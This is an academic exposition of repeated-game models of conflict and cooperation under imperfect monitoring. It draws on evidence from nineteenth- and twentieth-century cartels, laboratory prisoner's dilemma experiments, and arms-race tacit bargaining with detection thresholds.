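The dispute over Taiwan seems to involve misunderstanding. At the 2022 Shangri-La Dialogue, a security conference in Singapore, the American defence secretary said that his country's policy had not changed but that China's had. The Chinese minister blamed Taiwanese independence forces and outsiders for changing the status quo. Most Americans thought that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan fitted existing policy, while China considered it a serious escalation. Both governments could see the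 visit, so the difficulty was how each would interpret it.

### One error under three kinds of information

To study how such uncertainty develops, Acemoglu and Wolitzky use a repeated version of their assurance game between normal players and bad ones, who are always hostile. In this example, a normal player gets 1 if both sides are peaceful, 0.5 if it is hostile towards a peaceful rival, 0 if both are hostile, and −1.5 if it is peaceful towards a hostile rival. A moves first in odd periods and B in even ones. The other player gets a signal of this opening move and then replies. A peaceful opening looks hostile with probability π, here 0.1, but a hostile opening never looks peaceful.

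Players care only about the current period. Opening peacefully gains 1 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it fails, so it must succeed at least 60% of the time to be worthwhile. It succeeds only if the rival is normal and sees the move correctly. Moves are seen correctly 90% of the time, so a normal player opens peacefully only if it believes the chance that its rival is bad is below one-third.

Let μ be the initial chance that a rival is bad, here 0.1. A bad rival always produces a hostile signal. A normal one does so only if an error occurred somewhere along the way. If an error at any of n points could have caused the signal, the chance that the rival is bad becomes

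**μ / [μ + (1 − μ)(1 − (1 − π)ⁿ)].**

With one possible point of error, this is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1), or about 0.53. It falls to 0.37 with two points and 0.29 with three. The more chances there were for an innocent mistake, the less a hostile signal reveals about the rival.

Now suppose both players are normal and B misreads A's peaceful opening in period 1. B's estimate of the probability that A is bad rises to 0.53, so B replies with hostility and opens period 2 the same way. The table shows the opening moves if no further errors occur.

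| Period | Opening player | Public signals | Private signals, full memory | Private signals, one-period memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | peaceful, but B sees hostility | peaceful, but B sees hostility | peaceful, but B sees hostility |
| 2 | B | hostile | hostile | hostile |
| 3 | A | peaceful | hostile | hostile |
| 4 | B | peaceful | hostile | peaceful |

With public signals, A knows that B received a hostile signal. A normal B would respond to it with hostility, so B's move in period 2 gives A no reason to trust B less. A's estimate stays at 0.1, and A opens peacefully in period 3. B has a 90% chance of seeing this correctly, and one peaceful signal proves that A is normal, because bad players never produce one. If B misreads the move again, A tries again in period 5. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two normal players eventually settle into peace with probability 1.

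With private signals, A sees hostility in period 2 without knowing why. B may have misread A's first move, or A may be misreading B's. Because either error is possible, A's estimate is 0.37, which is above one-third, so A opens with hostility in period 3. B expected this whether A was normal or bad, so B's estimate stays at 0.53. Neither player learns anything more, and they remain in conflict forever. In this example, this happens to one in ten pairs of normal players. The other pairs avoid it because B reads A's first move correctly, knows from then on that A is normal, and keeps opening peacefully even after later errors.

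The last column comes from the model in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014), designed for groups whose members know that a conflict exists but not how it began. Each generation sees only the previous generation's last move towards it. When B sees hostility in period 3, an error in any of the three periods so far could explain it. B's estimate is therefore 0.29, and it opens peacefully in period 4. These players try for peace again every third period, until another error starts a new conflict. A player with full memory doesn't try again, because it remembers that the first hostile signal came before its rival had anything to retaliate for, so only one error could explain that signal.

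Acemoglu and Wolitzky compare these cycles to Colombia's civil wars between Liberals and Conservatives, which broke out seven times between 1851 and 1899 and resumed in the 1940s. A power-sharing agreement ended the conflict in 1957. Hardliners such as the Conservative Laureano Gómez led the negotiations, which suggests to Acemoglu and Wolitzky that the parties' preferences had not softened. But sharing power also changed what each party stood to gain from fighting, so the agreement does not show that a change in beliefs ended the war. The wars also came at irregular intervals, while the model's cycles are regular because players know how many periods have passed. In a version where they don't know, the cycles are irregular too.

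### Why rare errors do more damage

A player who rarely misreads its rival will treat a hostile signal almost as proof of bad intentions. The next table applies the short-memory model to two normal players, with the same payoffs and an initial mistrust of 10%.

| Error rate | Estimate that the rival is bad after one hostile signal | Periods between fresh attempts at peace | Share of periods with hostility |
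|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 53% | 3 | 19% |
| 1% | 92% | 19 | 9.4% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 183 | 8.7% |

Cutting errors from 1% to 0.1% makes conflicts start about a tenth as often but last about ten times as long. Even as the error rate approaches zero, the share of periods with hostility stays above 8%. The political scientist Andrew Kydd had concluded from one-shot models that tragic conflicts between states seeking only security should be rare, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that this need not hold when players interact forever and remember little. With full memory, better monitoring does help in the example, because the same cut in errors lowers the chance of falling into the permanent trap from 10% to 1%.

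Reducing mistrust can help more than reducing errors. If initial mistrust is 1% instead of 10%, a hostile signal with a 10% error rate raises it to only 9%. Normal players then ignore the signal, and no conflict starts. If the error rate also falls to 1%, a hostile signal raises mistrust to 50%, and hostility returns in 1.5% of periods. In the model, conflict disappears as mistrust and errors both approach zero, but not if only errors do.

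Acemoglu and Wolitzky credit Fearon's *Coups, Police Shootings, and Nuclear War* (2020) with emphasising that signals of middling quality can be the worst. In a single period of their game, a player responds to an alarm with hostility if it puts the chance that its rival is bad above 25%. Suppose it initially puts that chance at 5%. With a 1% error rate, an alarm raises the estimate to 84%, so a normal player retaliates wrongly after 1% of peaceful openings. With a 10% error rate, the estimate rises to 34%, and the player retaliates wrongly after 10% of them. With a 20% error rate, it rises to 21%, so the player never retaliates. The poorest monitoring is therefore the safest for two normal players, but it leaves a normal player unprotected against a bad one.

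### How much the trap depends on the model

The trap is permanent largely because the players are short-sighted. In period 3 of the private-signal example, A would lose an average of 0.08 points by opening peacefully instead of with hostility, but it would have a 57% chance of convincing a normal B and starting a peace worth about 1 point a round. A would take that risk if it cared even slightly about the future, with a discount factor of about 0.13. When the error rate is 1%, A is much more suspicious. It would lose an average of 1.12 points by opening peacefully and have only a 15% chance of success, so it would need a discount factor of about 0.88. Patience can therefore break a trap, but players need more of it when errors are rare, because each alarm has done more damage to trust.

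Leaders can also choose gestures that are hard to misread. Acemoglu and Wolitzky give the example of Nelson Mandela, who wore the South African national rugby team's jersey at the 1995 World Cup even though many people associated it with apartheid. Their model does not formally include such leaders.

It also assumes that players never change type. A new government may have different aims, which would make old evidence less relevant and give the other side a reason to try again.

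Another assumption is that errors can make peaceful acts look hostile, but not the reverse. Rohner, Thoenig and Zilibotti (2013), in *War Signals*, allow errors in both directions and find that even public evidence can leave two groups in a lasting "war trap". In their model, two ethnic groups trade if they trust each other. A war, even one started by accident or by a belligerent minority, makes the attackers seem less cooperative, and trade declines. The groups then have less to lose from another war. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's account of the result, learning stops once peaceful and hostile groups would both go to war, because another war then reveals nothing about which kind the attackers are.

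Public signals bring peace in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model partly because a single peaceful signal is conclusive. Evidence of compliance with an arms agreement is seldom conclusive, since a satellite image without missiles does not prove that none exist. Rohner and his co-authors find that conflict persists in practice. Among 174 countries between 1949 and 2008, those that had a civil war in one five-year period were 36 percentage points more likely to have one in the next. Controlling for factors such as income, oil and ethnic divisions reduced the gap to 30 points. This persistence is consistent with a war trap, but grievances or leftover weapons could also make wars recur.

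### Patient players without communication

In a prisoner's dilemma, normal players are tempted to cheat too, and the private-signal problem described at the start of this section returns. *Efficient Collusion with Private Monitoring* (Kosenok, 2005) cites early work by Matsushima and Compte showing that players could not sustain any cooperation in a general class of such games. Those proofs restricted the strategies players could use, and later work found ways around them.

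In Kosenok's solution, the player who detects cheating makes the discovery public through its next move. Two firms each see their own price, which varies randomly within fixed limits. If one firm sees a price outside the range that cooperation can produce, it knows the other has cheated, but the cheat may not know it has been caught. The first firm therefore increases its output sharply in the next period, which pushes the cheat's price out of range too, and both firms then abandon the cartel together. If the random variation is small enough, the firms can keep the full monopoly profit at the same discount factors as under perfect monitoring, 9/17 or more. But the model has no false alarms, because honest conduct never produces an out-of-range price.

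Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki took a different approach in *A Robust Folk Theorem for the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002). Their strategies, which economists call belief-free, make a player's best move independent of what it thinks the other has seen. Take payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a discount factor of 0.9, and private alarms with 10% false alarms and 80% detection. Both sides start by cooperating and follow two rules:

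- After an alarm, a cooperating player switches to defection with probability 2/9.
- After a round without an alarm, a defecting player returns to cooperation with probability 1/9.

While A is cooperating, B gains 2 points by cheating but loses exactly 2 from the added risk that A will start defecting. While A is defecting, B gains 1 point by defecting too but loses exactly 1 because A becomes less likely to return to cooperation. B therefore expects the same total whatever it does, and never has to work out whether A's defection is a response to an alarm or an act of aggression. Each side averages 3 − 0.1 × 2/0.7, or about 2.71 points a round after discounting, the same as under the best trigger strategy with an equally accurate public alarm. The average approaches 3 as monitoring approaches perfection.

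This is reassuring in theory, but two governments would struggle to use such a strategy. The probabilities have to match the other side's payoffs and discount factor exactly. If B is more patient than A thinks, B strictly prefers to cooperate and has no reason to punish, so A can cheat safely. Even when the probabilities are right, a player has no reason to prefer following the rule, because every alternative gives the same payoff.

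Takuo Sugaya's *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* (2022) shows that sufficiently patient players can come close to full cooperation under almost any private monitoring that provides enough different signals, even if the signals are far from accurate and the players cannot talk. They divide the game into long blocks of rounds and use some of their moves as coded messages about what they have seen. But the theorem applies as the discount factor approaches 1, and its strategies are far too complicated to expect rivals to arrive at them independently.

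### What exchanging observations adds

Talking is a simpler way to share what each side has seen. If A tells B about the satellite image before resuming its missile tests, B has an innocent explanation for the tests. This moves the players towards the public version of the model by Acemoglu and Wolitzky, who suggest that reducing misunderstanding may be one of the most important things international organisations do. The United States and the Soviet Union could raise such questions privately in the Standing Consultative Commission, created under the ABM Treaty.

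A state planning to break the agreement could also claim to have seen an alarm. In the model, B learns of A's signal automatically, but in practice B has to decide whether to believe A. Two papers from 1998, one by Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima and the other by Olivier Compte, examined how players can give each other reasons to report honestly. One way is to ensure that a player's report affects only the other players' payoffs. This is easiest with at least three players, since A's report can then help decide whether B compensates C without affecting A's own payoff. As Mouraviev (2006) points out in *Private Observation, Tacit Collusion and Collusion with Communication*, Kandori, Matsushima and Compte could not measure how much communication helped, because they could not determine what players could achieve without it.

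In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna calculated a limit on what firms could earn without communication, and found conditions under which the firms could earn more by exchanging sales figures that nobody could verify. The method relies on comparing the reports. Two firms that charge the same price tend to have good and bad months together. A firm that secretly cuts its price weakens that link, so it can no longer predict what its rival will report.

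As a simplified example, suppose A and B each have a sensor that reads "high" half the time and "low" half the time, whether or not anybody cheats. If both sides comply, the same weather affects both sensors and their readings agree 95% of the time. If either side cheats, its activity disturbs the sensors and the readings agree only 50% of the time. One reading alone is therefore no evidence of whether anyone cheated. But if the two sides reveal their readings simultaneously, they can see whether the readings match. The chance of a mismatch is 5% if both complied and 50% if either cheated, so a mismatch has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favor of cheating.

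When both players report what they saw and mismatches are punished, a cheat cannot escape by lying. It doesn't know what the other side saw, so any report it makes has a 50% chance of matching. An honest player does best by telling the truth, since a false report would match only 5% of the time. In the two-signal game where cooperation is worth 1 and cheating gains 0.5, punishing mismatches lets the players keep 0.94 points a round, whereas their separate readings alone could not sustain any cooperation. The method fails if one side can hear the other's report first and copy it. It also doesn't reveal who cheated, so the punishment has to fall on both.

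Exchanging observations also has drawbacks. In Mouraviev's model, firms can meet to disclose verifiable records of their past output, but competition authorities may discover the meetings and fine them. Very patient firms can deter cheating without meeting, and the records would not help very impatient firms, because a firm that cheated would do so openly. Meetings are most profitable for firms with intermediate patience, provided that the expected fine is not too large. For states, the main drawback is more likely to be exposing intelligence sources. A might clear up a false alarm by showing B the satellite image, but B would also learn what A's satellites can detect and what they miss.

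## Evidence from cartels and laboratory games

The models describe what players should do if they understand the game and pursue their own interests, while cartel records and laboratory experiments show what some real players did.

### Railway price wars in the 1880s

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the Atlantic coast. It was legal at the time and openly set an official freight rate and each company's share of the traffic. Merchants could also ship grain across the Great Lakes, which was slower and cheaper, but ice closed that route from November to late April.

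Freight rates can fall because of weak demand or lower costs as well as a price war. To separate these causes, Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, used weekly rates and tonnages from 1880 to 1886 to estimate customers' demand and the railways' pricing together. He allowed the mark-up over cost to switch between a high and a low level, and inferred from the data which weeks had which level. He rejected the hypothesis that changes in demand and costs alone explained the movements in rates.

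*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) lists Porter's estimates year by year. The cartel held throughout 1880 and 1883 but for only half of 1881 and 1885. In all, it spent 82 of 328 weeks in price wars. A Senate report from 1893 suggests a total of 77 weeks, while trade press reports from the time suggest 125, so the exact dates remain uncertain.

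Porter's test shows that the cartel switched between two kinds of pricing, but not why. Ellison (1994) compared two explanations. In Green and Porter's model, an unexpected fall in demand sets off a price war. In Rotemberg and Saloner's theory, firms are most tempted to undercut each other when demand is high but about to fall, because the immediate gain is then large compared with the future profits they risk. Ellison also looked for signs of cheating in the traffic of individual railways, such as one company carrying far more than its usual share. Unexpected changes in demand helped to explain when price wars began, but the signs of cheating explained little. Ellison claimed only "some support" for Green and Porter.

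Mariuzzo and Walsh traced the unexpected changes to the grain market. They compared New York futures prices, which show what traders expected, with the prices grain later fetched. The cartel tended to break down after traders misjudged the New York price. Predictable changes, such as the yearly closing of the lakes, affected the railways' mark-ups but did not start price wars.

This fits Green and Porter's account of a cartel whose members all comply. But in their model nobody can observe demand, whereas railway managers could read grain prices in the newspapers and might have allowed for at least part of each demand shock. We also can't tell from weekly rates whether the managers had planned a price war as a response to any slump or started one because they mistook a slump for cheating.

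### How the Sugar Institute handled suspected cheating

The private papers of another cartel do show what its members believed. The Sugar Institute, founded in December 1927, had fourteen member firms with nearly all U.S. cane sugar refining capacity. Louis Placé, a vice president of McCahan, a mid-sized refiner in Philadelphia, wrote more than 500 pages of candid notes on its meetings between January 1929 and mid-1930. Genesove and Mullin (2001), in *Rules, Communication and Collusion*, used these notes to study how the firms treated suspected cheats.

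The Institute standardised nearly every non-price term of sale to make secret discounts easier to detect, though it never fixed prices directly. For example, it required full details of every sale of damaged sugar, because a refiner could otherwise sell good sugar cheaply to a favoured customer and record it as water-damaged. These rules made the refiners less flexible. When large buyers in Buffalo asked for delivery by barge and were willing to pay the higher rail rate, the Institute refused because barge shipments could hide discounts. The refiners still gained overall, since their profit margin as a share of the price more than doubled.

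Firms usually brought their suspicions to the weekly meeting before they retaliated. The refiner American accused its rival Federal of giving a secret discount by loading barges free of charge. Federal replied that its contracts said "free on board", which it took to include loading. In another case, an investigator found an invoice that seemed to show a refiner selling to a banned broker. Placé examined the invoice and concluded that it was only a bookkeeping entry, and the Institute told all the refiners about the mistake.

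Even proven cheating rarely led to a price war. The offender typically confessed, made excuses or blamed a broker, then stopped, and the matter ended there. If a firm broke a rule openly or kept cheating, the others usually copied that specific violation. When one refiner cut its charge for rail deliveries to the barge rate, for example, its rivals did the same. The firms threatened to suspend the whole code only in the South, where cheating was widespread. When Godchaux answered a rival's violations with hidden ones of its own, the others told it to meet the competition openly.

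Genesove and Mullin conclude that the refiners accepted some cheating to avoid punishing firms wrongly, whereas the firms in Green and Porter's model accept wrongful punishment so that nobody cheats. The refiners had figures on each other's market shares, but in nearly a hundred meetings Placé recorded only four discussions of them that resembled their use in such models.

The trigger-strategy account therefore describes the refiners' last resort better than their usual practice. Green and Porter's mathematics still holds, but it assumes that firms cannot investigate an alarm, and the refiners could. Their practice fits the earlier calculation in which inspecting weak alarms allowed much smaller penalties. It is harder to reconcile with the theory of renegotiation, which suggests that frequent meetings let firms talk their way out of punishment. Genesove and Mullin found no case in which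 the refiners withdrew a threat or bargained away a punishment, though few of their punishments were severe.

Placé's notes cover eighteen months of one fairly successful cartel, but records of an earlier cartel support similar conclusions. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied American bromine producers from 1885 to 1914 and found that the firms' information and discount rates affected their success, as the models predict. Genesove and Mullin credit Levenstein's work on bromine with showing that cheating did not always lead to a price war.

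### Slow to anger in the laboratory

Unlike historians of cartels, experimenters can set the error rate and see what each player meant to do. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, had 384 volunteers at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with anonymous partners. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8, so it lasted eight rounds on average. In the main version, the computer created implementation errors by reversing one move in eight. Both players saw the resulting move, but only the player whose move was reversed learned of the error.

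Cooperating cost a player 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. When the benefit was 3, always defecting was the only equilibrium, and subjects cooperated in 32% of rounds. At the higher benefits, where cooperation could be an equilibrium, they cooperated in 49% to 61% of rounds. The next table shows how their behaviour changed with the error rate when the benefit was 8.

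| Error rate | Rounds with cooperation | Cooperation right after a partner's first defection | Return to cooperation after punishing | Estimated share who always defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% | 7% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% | 5% |
| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% | 23% |

Occasional errors made subjects much more lenient without reducing cooperation, but more frequent errors did reduce it. Across all the sessions with errors where cooperation could be an equilibrium, subjects cooperated 63% to 77% of the time right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13% to 42% in similar games without errors. Many said afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was an accident.

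Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which of 20 strategies best explained each group's moves. In the sessions with one error in eight where cooperation could be an equilibrium, about 60% of subjects used lenient strategies. The most common were:

- tit-for-two-tats;
- two-tits-for-two-tats, which also waits for two defections in a row but then defects twice;
- lenient versions of grim trigger, which wait for two or three consecutive rounds with a defection and then defect for ever.

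Most of this leniency came from counting defections, not from forgiving them at random as generous tit-for-tat does. Nobody appeared to use win-stay, lose-shift, even where it was an equilibrium. The list of strategies did not include contrite tit-for-tat, although subjects could have used it because they knew when their own moves had gone wrong.

Leniency was also profitable. In the sessions with the highest benefit from cooperation, tit-for-two-tats would have earned more against the other subjects than any other strategy that subjects used. Grim trigger would have earned 19% less, and always defecting 29% less. Yet nearly a quarter of subjects in those sessions seem to have always defected. A player who never tries cooperation has little chance to learn that it is profitable, and these subjects were no more likely to try it next time after meeting a partner who opened by cooperating.

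Generosity by one side can also help sustain cooperation despite noise. In *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction*, Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar (2002) had people exchange coins with a programmed partner in a game where errors sometimes made a player give less than intended. The errors reduced cooperation when the partner returned exactly what it had received, but cooperation largely recovered when the partner returned one coin more.

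### What players know about each other's errors

If noise reduces cooperation mainly by hiding intentions, revealing them should restore it. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, tested this by showing subjects what their partners had meant to do as well as what they had done. Cooperation rose to about the level seen in games without errors. Most subjects responded only to intentions, and they used simpler strategies based on fewer past rounds.

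Governments can only state their intentions, and they may lie. *I'm just a soul whose intentions are good* (Arechar, Dreber and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which subjects could send a message about their intended move. Most messages were honest, though most subjects lied at least occasionally. The messages increased cooperation when the returns to cooperating were high but reduced it when the returns were lower. A hotline or a consultative commission may therefore do little to sustain an agreement when the parties see little benefit in keeping it.

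The theory also predicts that private signals make cooperation much harder than public ones do. Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019), in *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, compared the two while keeping expected payoffs the same. Their 2015 working paper reports on 206 subjects at New York University, whose games continued after each round with probability 0.9. Some subjects saw every move correctly. The rest faced perception errors, with each signal about a player's move wrong 10% of the time. When signals were public, both players saw both signals, and when they were private, each player saw only the signal about the other's move.

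| Monitoring | Rounds with cooperation | Estimated share using lenient strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 46% | 33% |
| Noisy, public | 58% | 48% |
| Noisy, private | 46% | 51% |

Subjects with private signals cooperated as often as those who saw every move. Their behavior did not match the simplest belief-free strategy, which requires a player to cooperate about 37 percentage points more often after a good signal than after a bad one. The actual difference was about 30 points. Many subjects looked further back than the latest signal. About a fifth of those with private signals seem to have kept a running score, adding a point for each good signal and subtracting one for each bad signal, and to have cooperated unless the score was negative. However, Aoyagi and colleagues showed everyone the full record after each game, so subjects could learn how often their suspicions had been wrong,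 which rival states can rarely do.

Noise can reduce cooperation. Evans and Sesmero (2022), in *Noisy Payoffs in Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that players cooperated less when random variation in payoffs could lead them to misjudge what their partners had done. In an earlier experiment, Aoyagi and Fréchette also found less cooperation as noise increased, in a game where the signal did not reveal which player had defected. This is consistent with the theoretical result that players lose more when the evidence doesn't identify who defected.

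Regular communication seems to help cooperation when monitoring is poor. Dvorak and Fehrler found that with noisy signals, cooperation was stable only if subjects could talk before every round. Subjects used these conversations to share what they had seen, and talking made them more lenient and forgiving. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had 126 people play with a chatbot and let them talk to it either before every round or only at the start of each game. Cooperation was high, and at first about the same as between the human pairs in Dvorak and Fehrler's data.

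### How far firms and volunteers can stand in for states

The Harvard volunteers earned $22 on average, including $10 for turning up, and typically took 1.3 seconds to choose a move. Even at the highest benefit, a partner's defection cost them only 27 cents. They also knew the payoffs and the exact error rate, and they could practise on about ten partners. A government that receives a suspicious radar reading has to estimate how often the radar is wrong, and it cannot start again with a new rival. The low stakes and the known error rate made it easier to ignore a first defection, so governments would probably be less lenient than the volunteers were.

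Governments also decide as groups, and Van Lange and colleagues cite evidence that groups cooperate less with each other than individuals do. But governments can inspect, negotiate and vary the size of their responses, which most of these subjects could not. Laboratory signals are becoming more realistic. In Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025), how strongly the public signals are correlated depends on what both players do, much as in Awaya and Krishna's theory.

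Leniency might carry over to states, since it did not seem to come from kindness. Fudenberg and his co-authors also asked their subjects to divide money with a stranger, and those who gave more were no more likely to overlook a partner's first defection. If leniency is mostly a calculated response to noise, a self-interested government could make the same calculation.

Firms resemble states more closely than laboratory subjects do. They are organisations with a lot at stake, they deal with the same rivals for years, and they don't fully control the people who act for them. The sugar refiners' brokers earned commission on every sale and had a stronger motive to cheat than the refiners did, so a dishonest refiner could blame its broker. A government can blame a local commander or a weapons laboratory in the same way. But the railways could fight price wars for a quarter of the time and still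 return to collusion, whereas a state that overlooks a serious violation may lose a military position it can't regain. The cartel evidence is therefore most relevant to agreements in which each violation does limited damage.

Neither kind of evidence is much help in predicting the behavior of a rival that sets out to exploit leniency. In the Harvard games, a player could have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and then playing a lenient strategy. Almost nobody did, but the subjects had only about 90 minutes to discover this approach, while a government planning to cheat could study its rival's responses for years.

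## Tacit bargaining in arms races with uncertain detection

Players in most of the laboratory games either cooperated or defected, and they learned the result within seconds. A government in an arms race chooses how many weapons to build. Its rival can only estimate that number, often long after construction began, and must then decide how many to build itself.

Suppose two states, A and B, decide each year how many missiles to add. A state that adds x missiles gains 10x − x² points, since each extra missile is less useful than the one before, and loses 8 points for every missile its rival adds. Each state does best by adding five, whatever its rival does. But if both add five, each scores −15, while if both add one, each scores 1, the most they can achieve together. The table shows what happens if they agree on one missile a year and only B keeps to it.

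| Missiles A adds | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 8 | −7 |
| 3 | 13 | −15 |
| 4 | 16 | −23 |
| 5 | 17 | −31 |

The first missile over the limit gains A 7 points and the fourth only 1, while each one lowers B's score by 8. Slight cheating therefore brings A a large gain, and it is also the hardest kind to detect.

### Bargaining through actions

Rivals can influence each other's arms buildups without negotiating. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960), Thomas Schelling used "tacit bargaining" to mean bargaining in which the parties cannot communicate fully or at all. His main example was limited war, in which enemies may both refrain from using certain weapons even though they are not talking.

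In *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, the political scientist George Downs and the statistician David Rocke apply the idea of tacit bargaining to arms races. They define it as an attempt to change another state's policy through one's own behaviour instead of diplomatic exchanges. A retaliatory tariff is one example. They call such attempts bargaining rather than coercion because the desired outcome requires some voluntary action from both sides. States usually combine actions with words. For example, Downs and Rocke cite a proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin that the United States temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of use, partly by sending submarines to the Antarctic and piling 20 metres of earth over missile silos. If the Soviet Union did the same within six weeks, the arrangement would become permanent.

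In *Arms Races and Cooperation*, Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) compared tacit bargaining with formal negotiation and with unilateral action, such as building defences. Defences don't necessarily slow an arms race. Suppose A's new defences make each of B's missiles about 10% less effective. B now needs about 10% more missiles for the same military effect, but the higher cost may lead B to settle for less. Depending on how sensitive B is to cost, it might build 5% more missiles, 5% fewer or the same number.

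The value of each approach depends on what the rivals want. An arms race requires only that each side would rather keep building along with its rival than cut back alone. This is true in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and Deadlock. The two sides may also have different preferences from each other. In a stag hunt, a convincing sign of peaceful intentions may be enough to end the race. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival must also expect its own building to bring a response. In Deadlock, a gesture achieves nothing, because the rival prefers the race to mutual restraint.

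Downs and colleagues also distinguish four sources of uncertainty:

- **Strategic misrepresentation.** A government may deliberately mislead its rival, as Soviet leaders did when they exaggerated their missile strength in the late 1950s. This is deception, not noise.
- **Imperfect intelligence.** A government may miscount its rival's weapons, which can cause false alarms and missed violations.
- **Problems of interpretation.** It may count the weapons correctly but misjudge why the rival built them.
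- **Problems of control.** Officials may not do what their leaders intended, which can cause implementation errors. In Graham Allison's account of the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy thought he had already ordered American missiles out of Turkey. Downs and colleagues cite this account but note that later research challenges it.

The naval race between Britain and France from 1840 to 1866 did not end in war. The British politician Richard Cobden argued that Britain's repeated panics over French shipbuilding rested on exaggerated reports. If he was right, Britain was reacting largely to false alarms.

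Argentina and Chile ended another naval race by negotiation in 1902. They gave up the warships they had on order and promised, for five years, to give 18 months' notice before enlarging their fleets. Warships took years to build and were hard to hide, so neither government needed very accurate intelligence. The notice period also gave each side time to respond before the other gained an advantage.

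### Making the first move

Without a negotiated deal, one side has to cut back first and see what the other does. Downs and Rocke simulated this choice for a state that doesn't know which of three strategies its rival is using. The rival may match the state's latest change or keep building at its old rate. It may also reciprocate cautiously, answering a cut with a smaller cut, halfway between its own last increase and the state's.

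Suppose both sides have been adding 10 missiles a turn and A cuts its increase to 4. A reciprocating B then adds 4, a cautious B adds 7, and an unresponsive B adds 10. If A matches a cautious B from then on, both settle at 7. If A stays at 4, B's increases fall to 5.5, then 4.75, and approach 4. Staying at 4 therefore draws more restraint from a cautious B than matching does, but if B is unresponsive, A falls another 6 missiles behind each turn.

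A also has to work out what kind of rival it faces. If its estimates of B's building have a standard error of 3 missiles, an estimate of 7 fits full reciprocation and no response equally well, because it is one standard error from the number expected in each case.

Bias can ruin tacit bargaining even without random errors. Suppose each side matches the other but overestimates every increase by 2 missiles. A adds 4, B sees 6 and adds 6, A sees 8 and adds 8, and B returns to adding 10. Downs and Rocke included a bias towards seeing the rival's conduct as worse than it was. They remark that a larger bias would have made tacit bargaining almost impossible and a smaller one would have been historically naive.

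They also varied the size of the opening gesture. The payoffs at the start of this section show why size matters. Both states are adding five missiles a year, and A cuts its rate for one year. If B matches the cut, both stay at the lower rate. If not, A returns to five. The last column shows how likely B must be to match the cut for it to be worthwhile to a government with a discount factor of 0.9.

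| Size of A's cut | Cost to A that year | A's yearly gain if B matches | Chance of matching needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 missile | 1 | 7 | 1.6% |
| 2 missiles | 4 | 12 | 3.7% |
| 3 missiles | 9 | 15 | 6.7% |
| 4 missiles | 16 | 16 | 11.1% |

A small cut sacrifices little, but B may not notice it. Suppose B's estimates have a standard error of 2 missiles. An estimate below 3 is only about twice as likely after a cut of one missile as after no cut, but more than five times as likely after a cut of four. A government that wants its rival to understand the signal may therefore have to make a larger concession. Kennedy and Khrushchev tried announcing such concessions in 1963.

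These calculations make failure look fairly harmless because A can resume building the next year. Downs and Rocke's simulation has a similar limitation. It begins with each state already building at the rate that is best for itself, so a failed gesture cannot make the race much worse.

### Where to set the threshold

Rivals that have agreed on a limit must still decide when to respond to signs that the other side has exceeded it. Downs and Rocke (1990), in *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control*, treat both slowing an arms race and keeping an agreement as tacit bargaining. Even with a signed treaty, each government influences the other partly through what it builds and which apparent violations it responds to.

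Matching the rival's estimated arsenal would be the closest equivalent of tit-for-tat. Suppose a treaty allows each side 100 missiles, and each side's estimates have a standard error of 10. If A adjusts its arsenal to its estimate of B's, and B then does the same, the errors accumulate. The standard deviation of the arsenal's size is 20 missiles after four such adjustments and 50 after 25, although neither side wanted to depart from 100. The arsenals therefore drift, whereas tit-for-tat players with only two possible moves alternated between cooperating and defecting.

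A threshold prevents small errors from having this effect. As with Green and Porter's trigger price, A responds only when the evidence passes a fixed level. If the errors follow a normal distribution and B has exactly 100 missiles, A's estimate will exceed 110 about 16% of the time and 120 about 2% of the time. The table shows how often each threshold would produce a response.

| B's true number of missiles | Response if estimate exceeds 110 | Response if estimate exceeds 120 |
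|---|---|---|
| 100 (complies) | 16% | 2% |
| 105 | 31% | 7% |
| 110 | 50% | 16% |
| 120 | 84% | 50% |
| 130 | 98% | 84% |

With the threshold at 110, a build-up of 10 missiles goes undetected half the time, and an honest B has a 58% chance of at least one false alarm over five years of independent estimates. Raising the threshold to 120 cuts that chance to 11%, but a build-up of 20 missiles then goes undetected half the time.

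Comparing the two thresholds also requires knowing how severe the response must be. Suppose each missile over the limit is worth 1 point a year to B. Building one extra missile raises the chance of a response from 15.9% to 18.4% with the lower threshold, and from 2.3% to 2.9% with the higher one. To outweigh the gain from that missile, the response must take about 39 points from B in the first case and 168 in the second. If B stays within the limit, it then loses an average of 6.2 points a year to false alarms under the lower threshold and 3.8 under the higher.

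The higher threshold therefore harms honest states less, provided that A can make a 168-point penalty credible. Domestic politics may prevent this, which is one reason Downs and Rocke's later work on "optimal imperfection" has milder punishments. But a mild penalty can fail to deter large violations. With the threshold at 110 and a 39-point penalty, 40 extra missiles would gain B 40 points and add only about 33 points to its expected penalties, because A can hardly punish B more than once a year, however much B builds. A could solve this by punishing larger estimated violations more severely.

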